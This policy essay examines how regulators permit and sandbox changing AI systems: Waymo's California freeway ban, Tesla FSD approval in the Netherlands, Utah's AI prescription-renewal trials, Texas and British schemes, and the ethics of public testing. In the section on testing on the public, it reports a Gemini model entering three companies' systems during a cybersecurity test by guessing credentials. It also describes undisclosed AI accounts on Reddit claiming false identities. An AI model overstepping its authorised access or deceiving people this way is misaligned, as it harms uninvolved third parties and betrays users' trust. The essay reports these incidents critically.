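In November 2026 the department restricted the permit of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

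The department barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) confirms that the order covers deployment and driverless testing. Waymo may still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company also paused its freeway service in other states, where the California order does not apply.

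The department acted even though nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but it already knew about the fault. Waymo cars had entered construction zones in May, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo had paused freeway rides, filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed service later in the year. Before lifting the order, the department now wants proof that the system reliably detects construction zones and emergency vehicles. That is a better requirement than a promise of new software, since the last fix evidently did not work.

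### Limits on number, purpose and territory

California mainly limits where, when and under what conditions a vehicle may drive. Other laws limit the number of vehicles, the purpose of a journey or the country in which an approval is valid.

American federal law does not require approval before a company sells a car. The maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it doesn't. Some standards assume a human driver, for instance by requiring mirrors. A maker that wants to omit such equipment can apply for a temporary exemption. Exemptions based on equivalent safety have long been limited to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

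In 2020 NHTSA gave Nuro such an exemption for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people. It allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years without mirrors or an ordinary windscreen, and required Nuro to report on their operation and inform the communities where they would drive. The cap limits the damage one bad design can do, but it applies only to vehicles that depart from the standards. Waymo's converted Jaguars have a steering wheel and mirrors, so a company could put 20,000 cars like them on the road without an exemption, even if their software was unpredictable.

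In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can issue a *testing permit* under section 1i of the Road Traffic Act for a vehicle whose automated functions are still under development. The holder may use the vehicle only for testing. A reliable driver must supervise it at all times, unless it is designed to drive without one, in which case a qualified technical supervisor must be present on site. The on-site requirement is stricter than California's second stage, in which the supervisor may sit in a remote control room. The German authority can add conditions whenever it needs to. Regular driverless service requires a different permit and an operating area approved under state law.

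The European Union at first limits where an approval for new vehicle technology is valid. Under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, a maker can seek approval for new technology that does not fit the existing rules if it shows that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority may grant a provisional approval, which is initially valid only in that authority's country. Other member states may accept it for their territory while the European Commission decides, with a vote by the member states, whether to authorise approval for the whole EU. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

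### Tesla in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used this article to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, but RDW stresses that the system only assists the driver, who remains responsible and must always stay in control. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval combines a United Nations regulation on driver assistance with exemptions under Article 39. It also reports that the test programme covered 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 4,500 scenarios on test tracks and more than 13,000 rides with customers.

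After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW had compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, adds that RDW's own experts checked how Tesla had gathered its figures and repeated the statistical analysis. RDW also collected data itself and reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents.

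This is a more thorough check than reading a company's summary, but the comparison has a weakness. If the people in the test cars were more attentive than ordinary Tesla owners, they, not the system, would account for some of the safety. The 24 million kilometres likewise show how well the system and its driver do together, so they give little reason to let the system drive alone.

The approval did not automatically apply in other countries. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* notes that a Dutch driver would probably have to switch the system off at the border. *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that RDW told the Commission in April that it would seek approval for the whole EU. In June Finland's transport agency was still deciding whether to accept the Dutch approval, and Traficom (2026) said it was examining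 the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. That is sensible, because test drives on Dutch roads are little evidence of how a system behaves on packed snow. The territorial limit gives other countries time to look for such problems before the system arrives.

### May a car learn while it drives?

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 18 allows vehicles that learn while in use, but only if the learning makes them safer. They must also meet the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle, and the learning must not undermine the other rules. The commission also suggested that a neutral body collect important traffic scenarios in a central catalogue, which it could use to develop tests for all makers.

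The rule's aim is sound, but it leaves open how anyone would check that the aim is met. A car that learns from its owner's daily commute might become smoother on that route and worse at spotting children elsewhere. As with the sepsis alarm that retrains every night, there would be too few serious cases for anyone to detect the decline. Manufacturers can avoid this problem by pooling data from many cars, testing each update before sending it out, and keeping the model in each car frozen between updates.

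European approval rules suit that method. UN Regulation 156, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires the maker to have a certified process for managing software updates. The maker must determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get the authority's agreement before releasing it. For example, a change to an approved steering function may need an extension of the approval, but an improved music player can go straight to customers.

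California does not require comparable approval for each update. A company with a deployment permit must apply for an amendment if it wants to add a car model, drive in a new area or on a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or change its hours of service. The amendment generally requires 25,000 more test miles. The list of such changes does not include new driving software, so a company could replace the model that steers every car in its fleet without an amendment.

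The department does have some control over updates. It can immediately suspend a permit if the cars have autonomous functions that the company did not disclose, and it can ask which software version was running during an incident. The company must certify that it will update its system to improve safety and to keep up with changes in traffic law. If the cars are privately owned, the company may not let the system drive on public roads until the owners have installed the latest released safety updates. California requires companies to keep updating their software, but it does not check most updates in advance.

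These permits mainly control where and how companies use a system. The companies still choose the training data, the model and the rewards. A restriction can influence those choices indirectly. For example, Waymo now has a strong reason to train its cars to handle construction zones, but the department does not supervise that training.

A change plan like those American regulators accept for medical devices would close part of this gap. Its tests could include past failures, such as the closure on Route 101.

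### Did the permits make growth safe?

Supporters of staged permits can point to Waymo. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company operates in 15 American cities and expands through closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Nobody could have collected this evidence if California had required it before the first driverless mile.

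These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they have driven, but weaker evidence that the permit system works. Cruise went through the same stages in the same city and received the same kinds of permit from the DMV. Waymo also built part of its record in Phoenix, and Arizona has no comparable sequence of permits. The companies may differ because of their engineering and management rather than anything the DMV examined. California's system proved most useful after the DMV issued the permits, when officials could remove Cruise's cars from the streets within a day and Waymo's from the freeways without closing the whole service.

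Crash rates also don't capture all of the danger. If a car drives past workers in a closed lane without hitting anyone, those miles still count as safe. The department was right to restrict Waymo over a known and repeated fault, even though its average record was good.

The strongest complaint about the system is that regulators depend on the companies for evidence. In California, the company counts the test miles, writes the safety case and certifies that its cars are safe. The department may consult outside experts but does not have to. Companies can also mark parts of their applications as confidential, so the public may see only a redacted version. Company officials sign the plans and reports under penalty of perjury, but this does little to guard against honest mistakes or omitted facts, and the Cruise case shows how much one omitted fact can matter.

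Officials have some independent evidence because self-driving cars operate in public. Another motorist filmed the Waymo car on Interstate 280. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car sends the department a copy.

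Witnesses can report what a car did, but officials need the company's recordings to find out what its software detected and how often it nearly made the same mistake on an empty road. California could follow the Dutch example by having its own experts recalculate the companies' results. It could also choose a random sample of journeys each month and demand the complete sensor data, so that a company could not decide which part of the video the department sees.

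## What do AI sandboxes outside the European Union permit?

California's permits cover one kind of product, while a general AI sandbox has to handle whatever companies bring, from acne apps to delivery robots. The schemes differ most in whether they change the law for the companies they admit. Utah and Texas let a company do something that state rules would otherwise forbid, and a bill in the US Senate would do the same for federal rules. Britain's medicines regulator helps companies work out how to meet the rules but waives none of them. The AI Act's sandboxes fall in between, since they can protect a company from fines but leave its duties in place.

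A rule that only doctors may renew prescriptions, for example, stops anyone from trying software that renews them without a doctor. But the rule exists to protect patients, so a state that lifts it has to protect them in another way.

### How Utah lifts a rule

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to sign *regulatory mitigation agreements* with companies. An agreement can suspend a rule, cap the fines for breaking it, or give the company time to correct a breach before it pays any penalty. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign.

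Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, anyone who uses AI, has or wants customers in Utah and would benefit from relief may apply. A health company first sends a proposal of two to ten pages. If officials like it, the company writes a second proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, which goes to outside experts in medicine, technology and public health. Officials also try to make a demonstration version of the product fail. The office publishes the signed agreement and the proposal without trade secrets. The public can therefore read the plan for a Utah trial, but may never see the exit report from a sandbox under the AI Act.

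The first two agreements attracted little attention. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, they covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. The third let software renew prescriptions.

### The Doctronic trial

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service staffed by doctors. It signed its contract with Utah in October 2025, and the state published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

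Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. She proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of her old pill bottle. The software compares the label with a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy. If they don't, or if the database shows a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

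The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 entries, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. It left out all controlled substances, such as opioids. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office adds that the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. In the same memorandum, the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and includes thyroid tests among the results that a fuller record would supply.

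Doctors check the software less as the trial goes on. Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software could send the renewal itself, and a doctor would review each one afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The state later made the first step stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office now requires 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs before it will consider moving that group to the second phase. This is a clear improvement, because 250 faultless renewals of allergy tablets would not show whether the system can renew blood thinners correctly.

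The agreement still has two weaknesses. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. It also requires the reviewing doctors to be licensed in Utah, but not to be independent of Doctronic.

Random sampling in the final phase would often miss rare errors. If Doctronic renewed 2,000 prescriptions in a month and four were dangerous, a 5 percent sample would miss all four about four times in five, and a 10 percent sample about two times in three. Most such errors would be found only if patients complained or pharmacists questioned the prescriptions.

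### What Utah waived and what it kept

Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company follows the agreement. It also waived some telehealth rules. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, which the state presents as proof that a professional remains responsible. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", but the agreement protects a doctor from discipline by the licensing division for unprofessional conduct if the doctor only lends a name to the renewal, relies on the software and never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue.

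The office now requires companies in its medical trials to insure themselves against malpractice claims over AI, or to show that they can pay such claims themselves, before they enrol a patient. Doctronic's agreement of October 2025 does not include this requirement. In May 2026 the office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial. Without these changes, the terms would have undermined the remedies that the state had promised to preserve for patients harmed by a bad renewal.

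Doctronic must report every month how many requests the software accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed, and include a random sample of cases. It must also pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the trial can continue only if the office extends it, which it can do up to twice, for a year each time.

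### The doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to demand that it suspend the trial immediately. The board's members had learned of the trial only after it began. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone must check each time whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it conflicts with anything new. A patient whose prescription is renewed without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

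The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand, that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals, and that a doctor was approving every renewal anyway.

That was a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since the first phase is hardly riskier than a doctor working with an assistant. It did not answer the board's real objection, which concerns the phases in which no doctor reviews a prescription before the pills are dispensed. Leaving the board out was also a mistake, because the state lost useful advice. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the office.

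The most serious medical problem is missing information. Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril had a hospital blood test six weeks ago that showed her kidneys failing, and nobody has told her yet. The dispensing database records the drugs she collected but not her test results. When the software asks about recent illness, she truthfully reports none, and it renews a drug that her doctor might have reduced or stopped.

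The office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records but decided only to encourage it. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people easier renewals would help most. The office also pointed out that existing practice is far from ideal. Busy clinics approve renewals in batches, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's approval.

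This comparison with ordinary care is the right one, and the memorandum describes its limits. A pharmacist sees the customer and may know her, and old test results matter most in long-term illness. A flaw in Doctronic's questions about a drug also affects everyone who renews it there, whereas a doctor who approves refills carelessly endangers only that doctor's own patients.

The board's criticism improved the trial. The state removed two drugs from it: flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

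### What has the trial shown so far?

About three months after the launch, the office summarised the results on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic's own analysis put the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the software might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

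In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to automated renewals soon. Results from this phase can show how often doctors agree with the software, but not what happens to patients when a doctor no longer catches its mistakes, which is what the rule was lifted to find out.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has since gone further, first by adding Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce lists benzodiazepines and antipsychotics among the exclusions. The software must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

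In September 2026 Nolla Health began a trial in which software issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the software issues the prescriptions and doctors review them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The trial ends on 5 October 2027.

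Choosing a new treatment is harder than renewing an old one, but Nolla's trial has tighter limits. The software may choose only among approved creams and gels for adults with mild or moderate acne, and it may not treat pregnant patients. Utah also set a pass mark this time, requiring the software to agree with doctors in at least 95 percent of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. After a serious injury or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

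A state cannot waive federal law, however. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the same article, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the trial. The same question applies to Doctronic, whose executives would not say whether they had sought permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A company that relies on that signal has no formal exemption, and the agency could still intervene.

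### Texas offers longer relief with fewer details

Texas opened its sandbox on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* permits a participant to test an AI system for a limited time and on a limited basis without the state licence or registration otherwise required. The Department of Information Resources runs the programme, and any agency that would normally regulate the product must also approve the test.

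The Texas programme is open to start-ups and established companies across industries. An applicant must describe the system and its intended use, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will limit any harm. It must also show compliance with federal AI law. A test can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule that Texas has waived.

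Texas will not waive the core prohibitions of its AI law. They include bans on systems designed to encourage suicide or crime, systems built to discriminate unlawfully, and social scoring by public bodies. Most of these bans depend on the developer's intent, so they offer little protection against unintended behaviour. If a careers chatbot unexpectedly began steering women away from engineering, its developer could plausibly argue that they had not meant it to discriminate.

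Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The state's AI council can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk. Unlike the Doctronic agreement, the statute sets no number of patients or customers and no stages of human review. How careful a test is depends on the conditions that officials attach to it, and with weak conditions it could amount to a three-year exemption from licensing.

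### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create a similar programme for federal regulations. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs, and remains a proposal. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, its waivers would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a maximum of ten years.

A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The company would name the regulations it wanted waived or changed, describe the risks to health, safety and consumers' finances, and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. The office would pass the application to the agencies responsible for those regulations, which would have 90 days to decide. If an agency did not answer in time, the office would assume that it had no objection. The company could appeal against a refusal,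 and the office could overrule the agency.

Cruz argues that old regulations hold back American developers and that sandbox participants must still obey other laws. His first argument is reasonable, because a rule that requires a human signature may block a useful product for reasons unrelated to safety. The bill would let a company test whether a rule does this, and it would require participants to report harmful incidents.

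But the procedure makes the second half harder to accept. The rules a company asks to have waived will often be the ones that protect people from its product, and the agency that understands the danger would not make the final decision. An agency's failure to respond would also have a greater effect than under the AI Act, since an overworked American agency could let through a two-year waiver rather than a six-month test. Over ten years, a company could replace its model dozens of times and still rely on the waiver officials granted for the first one.

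A better version would treat silence as a refusal for products that can injure people, and would require new evidence whenever the company makes a major change to the model.

### Britain tests medical AI without waiving rules

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Companies bring products that are difficult to assess under existing rules. The agency, the health service and outside experts then plan tests with the companies, in simulations, on existing data or in supervised clinical settings. A product that needs approval before sale still needs it after the tests.

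The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and covered seven technologies, including software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, tools for diagnosing cancer and eye disease, and an assistant for people receiving treatment for obesity. The agency used them to study how precisely a maker must define a product's purpose, how to approve later changes in advance, and how to monitor a product once hospitals use it.

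These questions are closer to the problem of changing systems than anything in Utah's or Texas's law. An obesity assistant built on a language model and sold only to encourage patients might drift into advising them on doses. An adviser can help the maker define that boundary and devise tests for it before thousands of patients use the product. But the Airlock cannot show what would happen if software took over a task that the law reserves for doctors.

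In October 2025 the British government proposed a second scheme, the *AI Growth Lab*, in which companies would test AI products while the government temporarily switched off or changed particular rules. It named health care, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as possible areas. The government could not switch off or change rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property. It took evidence until 2 January 2026, and the Lab is still a proposal.

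The promise to leave safety rules alone will be hard to keep, because a company and its customers can disagree about which rules those are. If a rule requires a qualified person to check a decision, the company may see it as red tape while its customers see it as a safety rule. Whoever decides which rules count as safety rules will have more influence over the Lab than whoever supervises the tests.

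### Japan started with places

Japan tried a simpler approach in 2003, when it designated parts of Fukuoka Prefecture as a special zone where companies and researchers could test robots in public. Other zones followed, including one in Tsukuba. Within them, authorities relaxed rules that hindered testing, such as those on road traffic. A physical boundary suits a walking robot, because an operator can catch it and switch it off, but it would do little to contain software that patients can reach from any phone.

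| Scheme | Scope | Duration | Relief | Supervision | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | AI products that a state rule blocks | 12 months, plus up to two more years | Suspended rules, capped fines or time to correct breaches | Monthly reports; staged review by doctors in prescribing trials | Either side can stop; the rule then applies again |
| Texas | AI systems that need a state licence or other permission | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | Waived rules and no state penalties for breaking them | Quarterly reports | Relief expires, or the state removes the company |
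| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | AI products that a federal regulation blocks | Two years, renewable up to ten | Waived or modified regulations | White House office and the responsible agencies | Relief expires or the government withdraws it |
| AI Airlock | Medical AI that is hard to assess | Fixed phases | None | MHRA with outside experts | Ordinary approval before sale |
| AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Several industries | Temporary, length not fixed | Selected rules switched off or changed | Licence conditions for each test | Ordinary rules return, or reform becomes permanent |
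| Japan's robot zones | Robots in designated places | Varies by zone | Exceptions to rules such as those on road traffic | Local authorities and police | Ordinary rules return, or reform follows |

### Did anyone design these schemes for systems that change?

Utah lifted a rule about who may renew a prescription. Its safeguards mostly give the software more freedom as it performs well, as an employer might do with a new employee. But the software could change after earning that freedom, because Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement, provides for using clinical outcomes to further train its AI.

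The agreement's count of patients or prescriptions is not tied to a version of the model. If Doctronic retrained its software after 240 blood pressure renewals, doctors might check only ten renewals by the new version before the group became eligible for the next phase. The office could refuse to move the group forward, but it would first have to know about the change and recognise its importance. It could solve the problem by requiring notice of every new version and restarting the count, as in the hiring trial, after any change that affects clinical decisions.

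Nolla's trial handles unpredictability better because it limits what the software can do, regardless of what the model has learned. A model that picks from a short list of creams may pick the wrong one, but it cannot prescribe a dangerous pill. This approach works only for tasks with a short list of acceptable answers.

The American schemes also have little to offer the makers of general chatbots, which are the least predictable products on sale. A company seeks relief only from rules that restrict it, and in most cases no rule requires permission to sell a chatbot. A patient who takes lisinopril can already ask a chatbot whether to stop taking it, and no official will have reviewed the answer. Utah's sandbox becomes relevant only when a company wants its software to sign the prescription.

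## When is it fair to test such systems on the public?

A trial exposes people to a system before anyone knows how safe it is. The usual defence of trials goes back to a dilemma that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, society could change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

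Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but whole cities depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed.

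AI may leave less time for examination than cars did. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that rapid adoption makes systems more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. Suppose a hospital installs the sepsis alarm and moves the nurses who watched for sepsis to other wards. If doctors discover a year later that the alarm misses certain patients, the hospital will no longer have the staff to do without it.

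### Small steps help if someone can undo them

Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon fix it. This is the basic argument for trying a system on a few people first.

A small trial does not always meet this test, because limiting a trial to a few hundred patients limits how many people it can hurt but not how badly. In Utah's acne trial, a patient who gets the wrong cream will probably notice a rash within days and stop using it. But a patient kept on a blood pressure drug that should have been stopped may suffer kidney damage for months before anyone notices.

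Croy objects that Collingridge's advice requires the foresight that he says people lack. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of the likely mistakes. In 1908, for example, nobody would have known to monitor the air. Croy therefore recommends keeping some correctable options among those under development, rather than demanding that every technology be correctable.

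The objection has much more force for general chatbots than for products with a narrow job. A company whose product renews prescriptions knows to look for wrong drugs and wrong doses. But people use general chatbots for so many things that those running a trial could carefully monitor the wrong harm.

The case for small steps fails if a single step is irreversible. A developer might give a model's weights to only 20 outside testers, but one leaked copy would make the release permanent. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report that Collingridge's answer was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) similarly argues that no single hidden failure should be able to trigger irreversible harm. This is a reason to offer a powerful model first on the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw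 it, and to decide later whether to publish the weights.

A trial can also reach people who were never part of it and had no chance to refuse. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test.

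### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, regards every introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. To judge such experiments, van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, started from three codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code. He adapted their rules into sixteen conditions under four principles of medical ethics:

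- **Avoiding harm.** The people responsible first use all other reasonable ways to learn about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They monitor the experiment while protecting privacy, are able and willing to change or stop it, contain the risks and expand gradually. They keep alternatives available and do not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.
- **Doing good.** It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society, and it is clear who runs, monitors, changes and stops the experiment.
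- **Respecting people's choices.** The people affected receive information, can influence the experiment and can withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body approves it.
- **Sharing burdens fairly.** Vulnerable people stay out, receive extra protection or benefit particularly. Risks and benefits fall fairly on different groups. Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation.

The list does not require each person's consent. Van de Poel gives three reasons. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. If a risk is collective, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, requiring individual consent would let one person veto a project that benefits everybody else. And nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown.

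An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a representative group could consent for people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, one member can still block everything, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that people outside the group have consented at all. He prefers to call the decision collective approval rather than consent, and to protect the minority through the other conditions.

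He allows weightier moral reasons to override any of the conditions, which he does not intend as a checklist. This flexibility is sensible but easy to abuse, since a company with a promising product will think its reasons are weighty. A stricter reading would require an experiment that fails one condition to do better on the others.

### Who can agree, and who can leave?

A patient who lets software renew her prescription can meet most of the conditions on choice. She knows she is dealing with software, and she can decline or ask for a doctor. But she cannot learn how often the software makes dangerous mistakes when no doctor checks its work, because the trial is meant to find that out. An honest consent form would include the fact that this rate is unknown.

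A patient's freedom to refuse or leave a trial depends on what other care she can get. If she has a family doctor, she loses little by refusing. If the nearest appointment is six weeks away and her pills run out on Friday, she may agree to almost anything. The fairest way to run such a trial is to guarantee a prompt appointment with a human to everyone who refuses, even though this makes the trial more expensive.

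Pedestrians do not get to choose whether to take part in a trial of driverless cars. They may not notice that the driver's seat is empty until the car is in front of them, and they can leave the trial only by staying off the streets. The woman whom a Cruise car dragged in San Francisco was in its path because another driver had hit her and thrown her there.

Nobody could run a road test that required every pedestrian's consent, because in a city of 800,000 people a single refusal would end it. Ordinary traffic does not depend on individual consent, because public authorities made it a permitted risk. A legislature can give a road test the same kind of approval by authorising it.

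Approval by a large majority may be unfair to the few who bear the risk. Most Californians live outside the cities where companies test driverless cars. Those cities receive notice of the tests but cannot refuse them. Giving each city a veto might stop useful tests everywhere. A public hearing and a duty to answer the city's objections before the permit takes effect would give residents influence without letting one council decide for the state.

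A similar problem arose in a field experiment on a Reddit debating forum, where undisclosed AI accounts argued with users. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines comments from the experiment. Some accounts claimed professional identities or traumatic experiences. The experiment stopped after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected. Asking only the people who received replies for consent would not have been enough, because the forum banned undisclosed automation and the experiment damaged the trust of all the forum's members.

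If individual consent is impracticable, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests obtaining a community's consent, giving public notice, or asking an independent ethics board to waive consent. All three protect people less than individual consent does. Public notice is the weakest, because a pedestrian who reads that a test will take place on her street still cannot refuse it, whereas an independent board can. The Reddit experiment would have been a poor candidate for any of the three, because it depended on deceiving the people it affected.

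### Who benefits, and who pays?

The patient gets her pills sooner, so the person who takes the risk also gets much of the benefit. This makes the trial easier to defend, although the company gains too and may later sell the product to wealthier patients elsewhere. If the state recruits mainly people without a doctor, it should make sure they can still use the service after the trial.

Passengers get rides and the company gets data, but the pedestrian gains only if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, and then no more than everyone else in the city. A company that tested mostly in a poor district but planned to sell rides mostly in a rich one would clearly fail the condition on fair burdens. Unlike a medical trial, a road test cannot exclude children and blind people, so the company should show that its cars respond safely to them before driving near a school.

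The patient and the pedestrian may both suffer irreversible harm, so compensation is important. The patient can at least read the terms before she agrees, and a regulator can strike out unfair ones, as Utah's AI office proposed to do with Doctronic's limit on damages. The pedestrian has no contract and cannot refuse the risk, so the company should pay for her injuries without her having to prove fault or a defect, much as German law already requires of a car's keeper.

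Strangers hurt by a software test have less protection, because the EU's product liability rules may not cover their losses. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. By van de Poel's standard, a company that cannot keep strangers out of its test should have to insure them before the test starts.

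### Different rules inside and outside a trial

A trial that suspends a rule also treats people unequally. It may let one firm do something its competitor can't, or remove a protection from one town's residents that people in the next town keep. Lawyers were long suspicious of experimental laws for this reason. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, argues that such inequality is lawful if the experiment has clear aims, a representative sample, and a fixed and reasonable period, and treats people no more differently than it needs to.

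She relies on an opinion by Advocate General Maduro, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, in a case about the steelmaker Arcelor. He reasoned that a legislator who wants to test a policy must apply it to some people before others, and that this is compatible with equal treatment if the trial is temporary and follows objective criteria.

The Arcelor case concerned the burdens on companies in an emissions trading scheme. Losing money to a competitor for a few years is less serious than losing the protection of a safety rule, so a trial that puts people's health at risk needs stronger safeguards before the same reasoning can justify it.

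Competitors can still fairly complain that a place in a sandbox gives a firm a financial advantage. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) cites a study in which firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. The public justification for giving one firm this advantage is that everyone learns from its trial, so an authority undermines that justification if it keeps the results secret. The AI Act nevertheless lets a company block the publication of its exit report.

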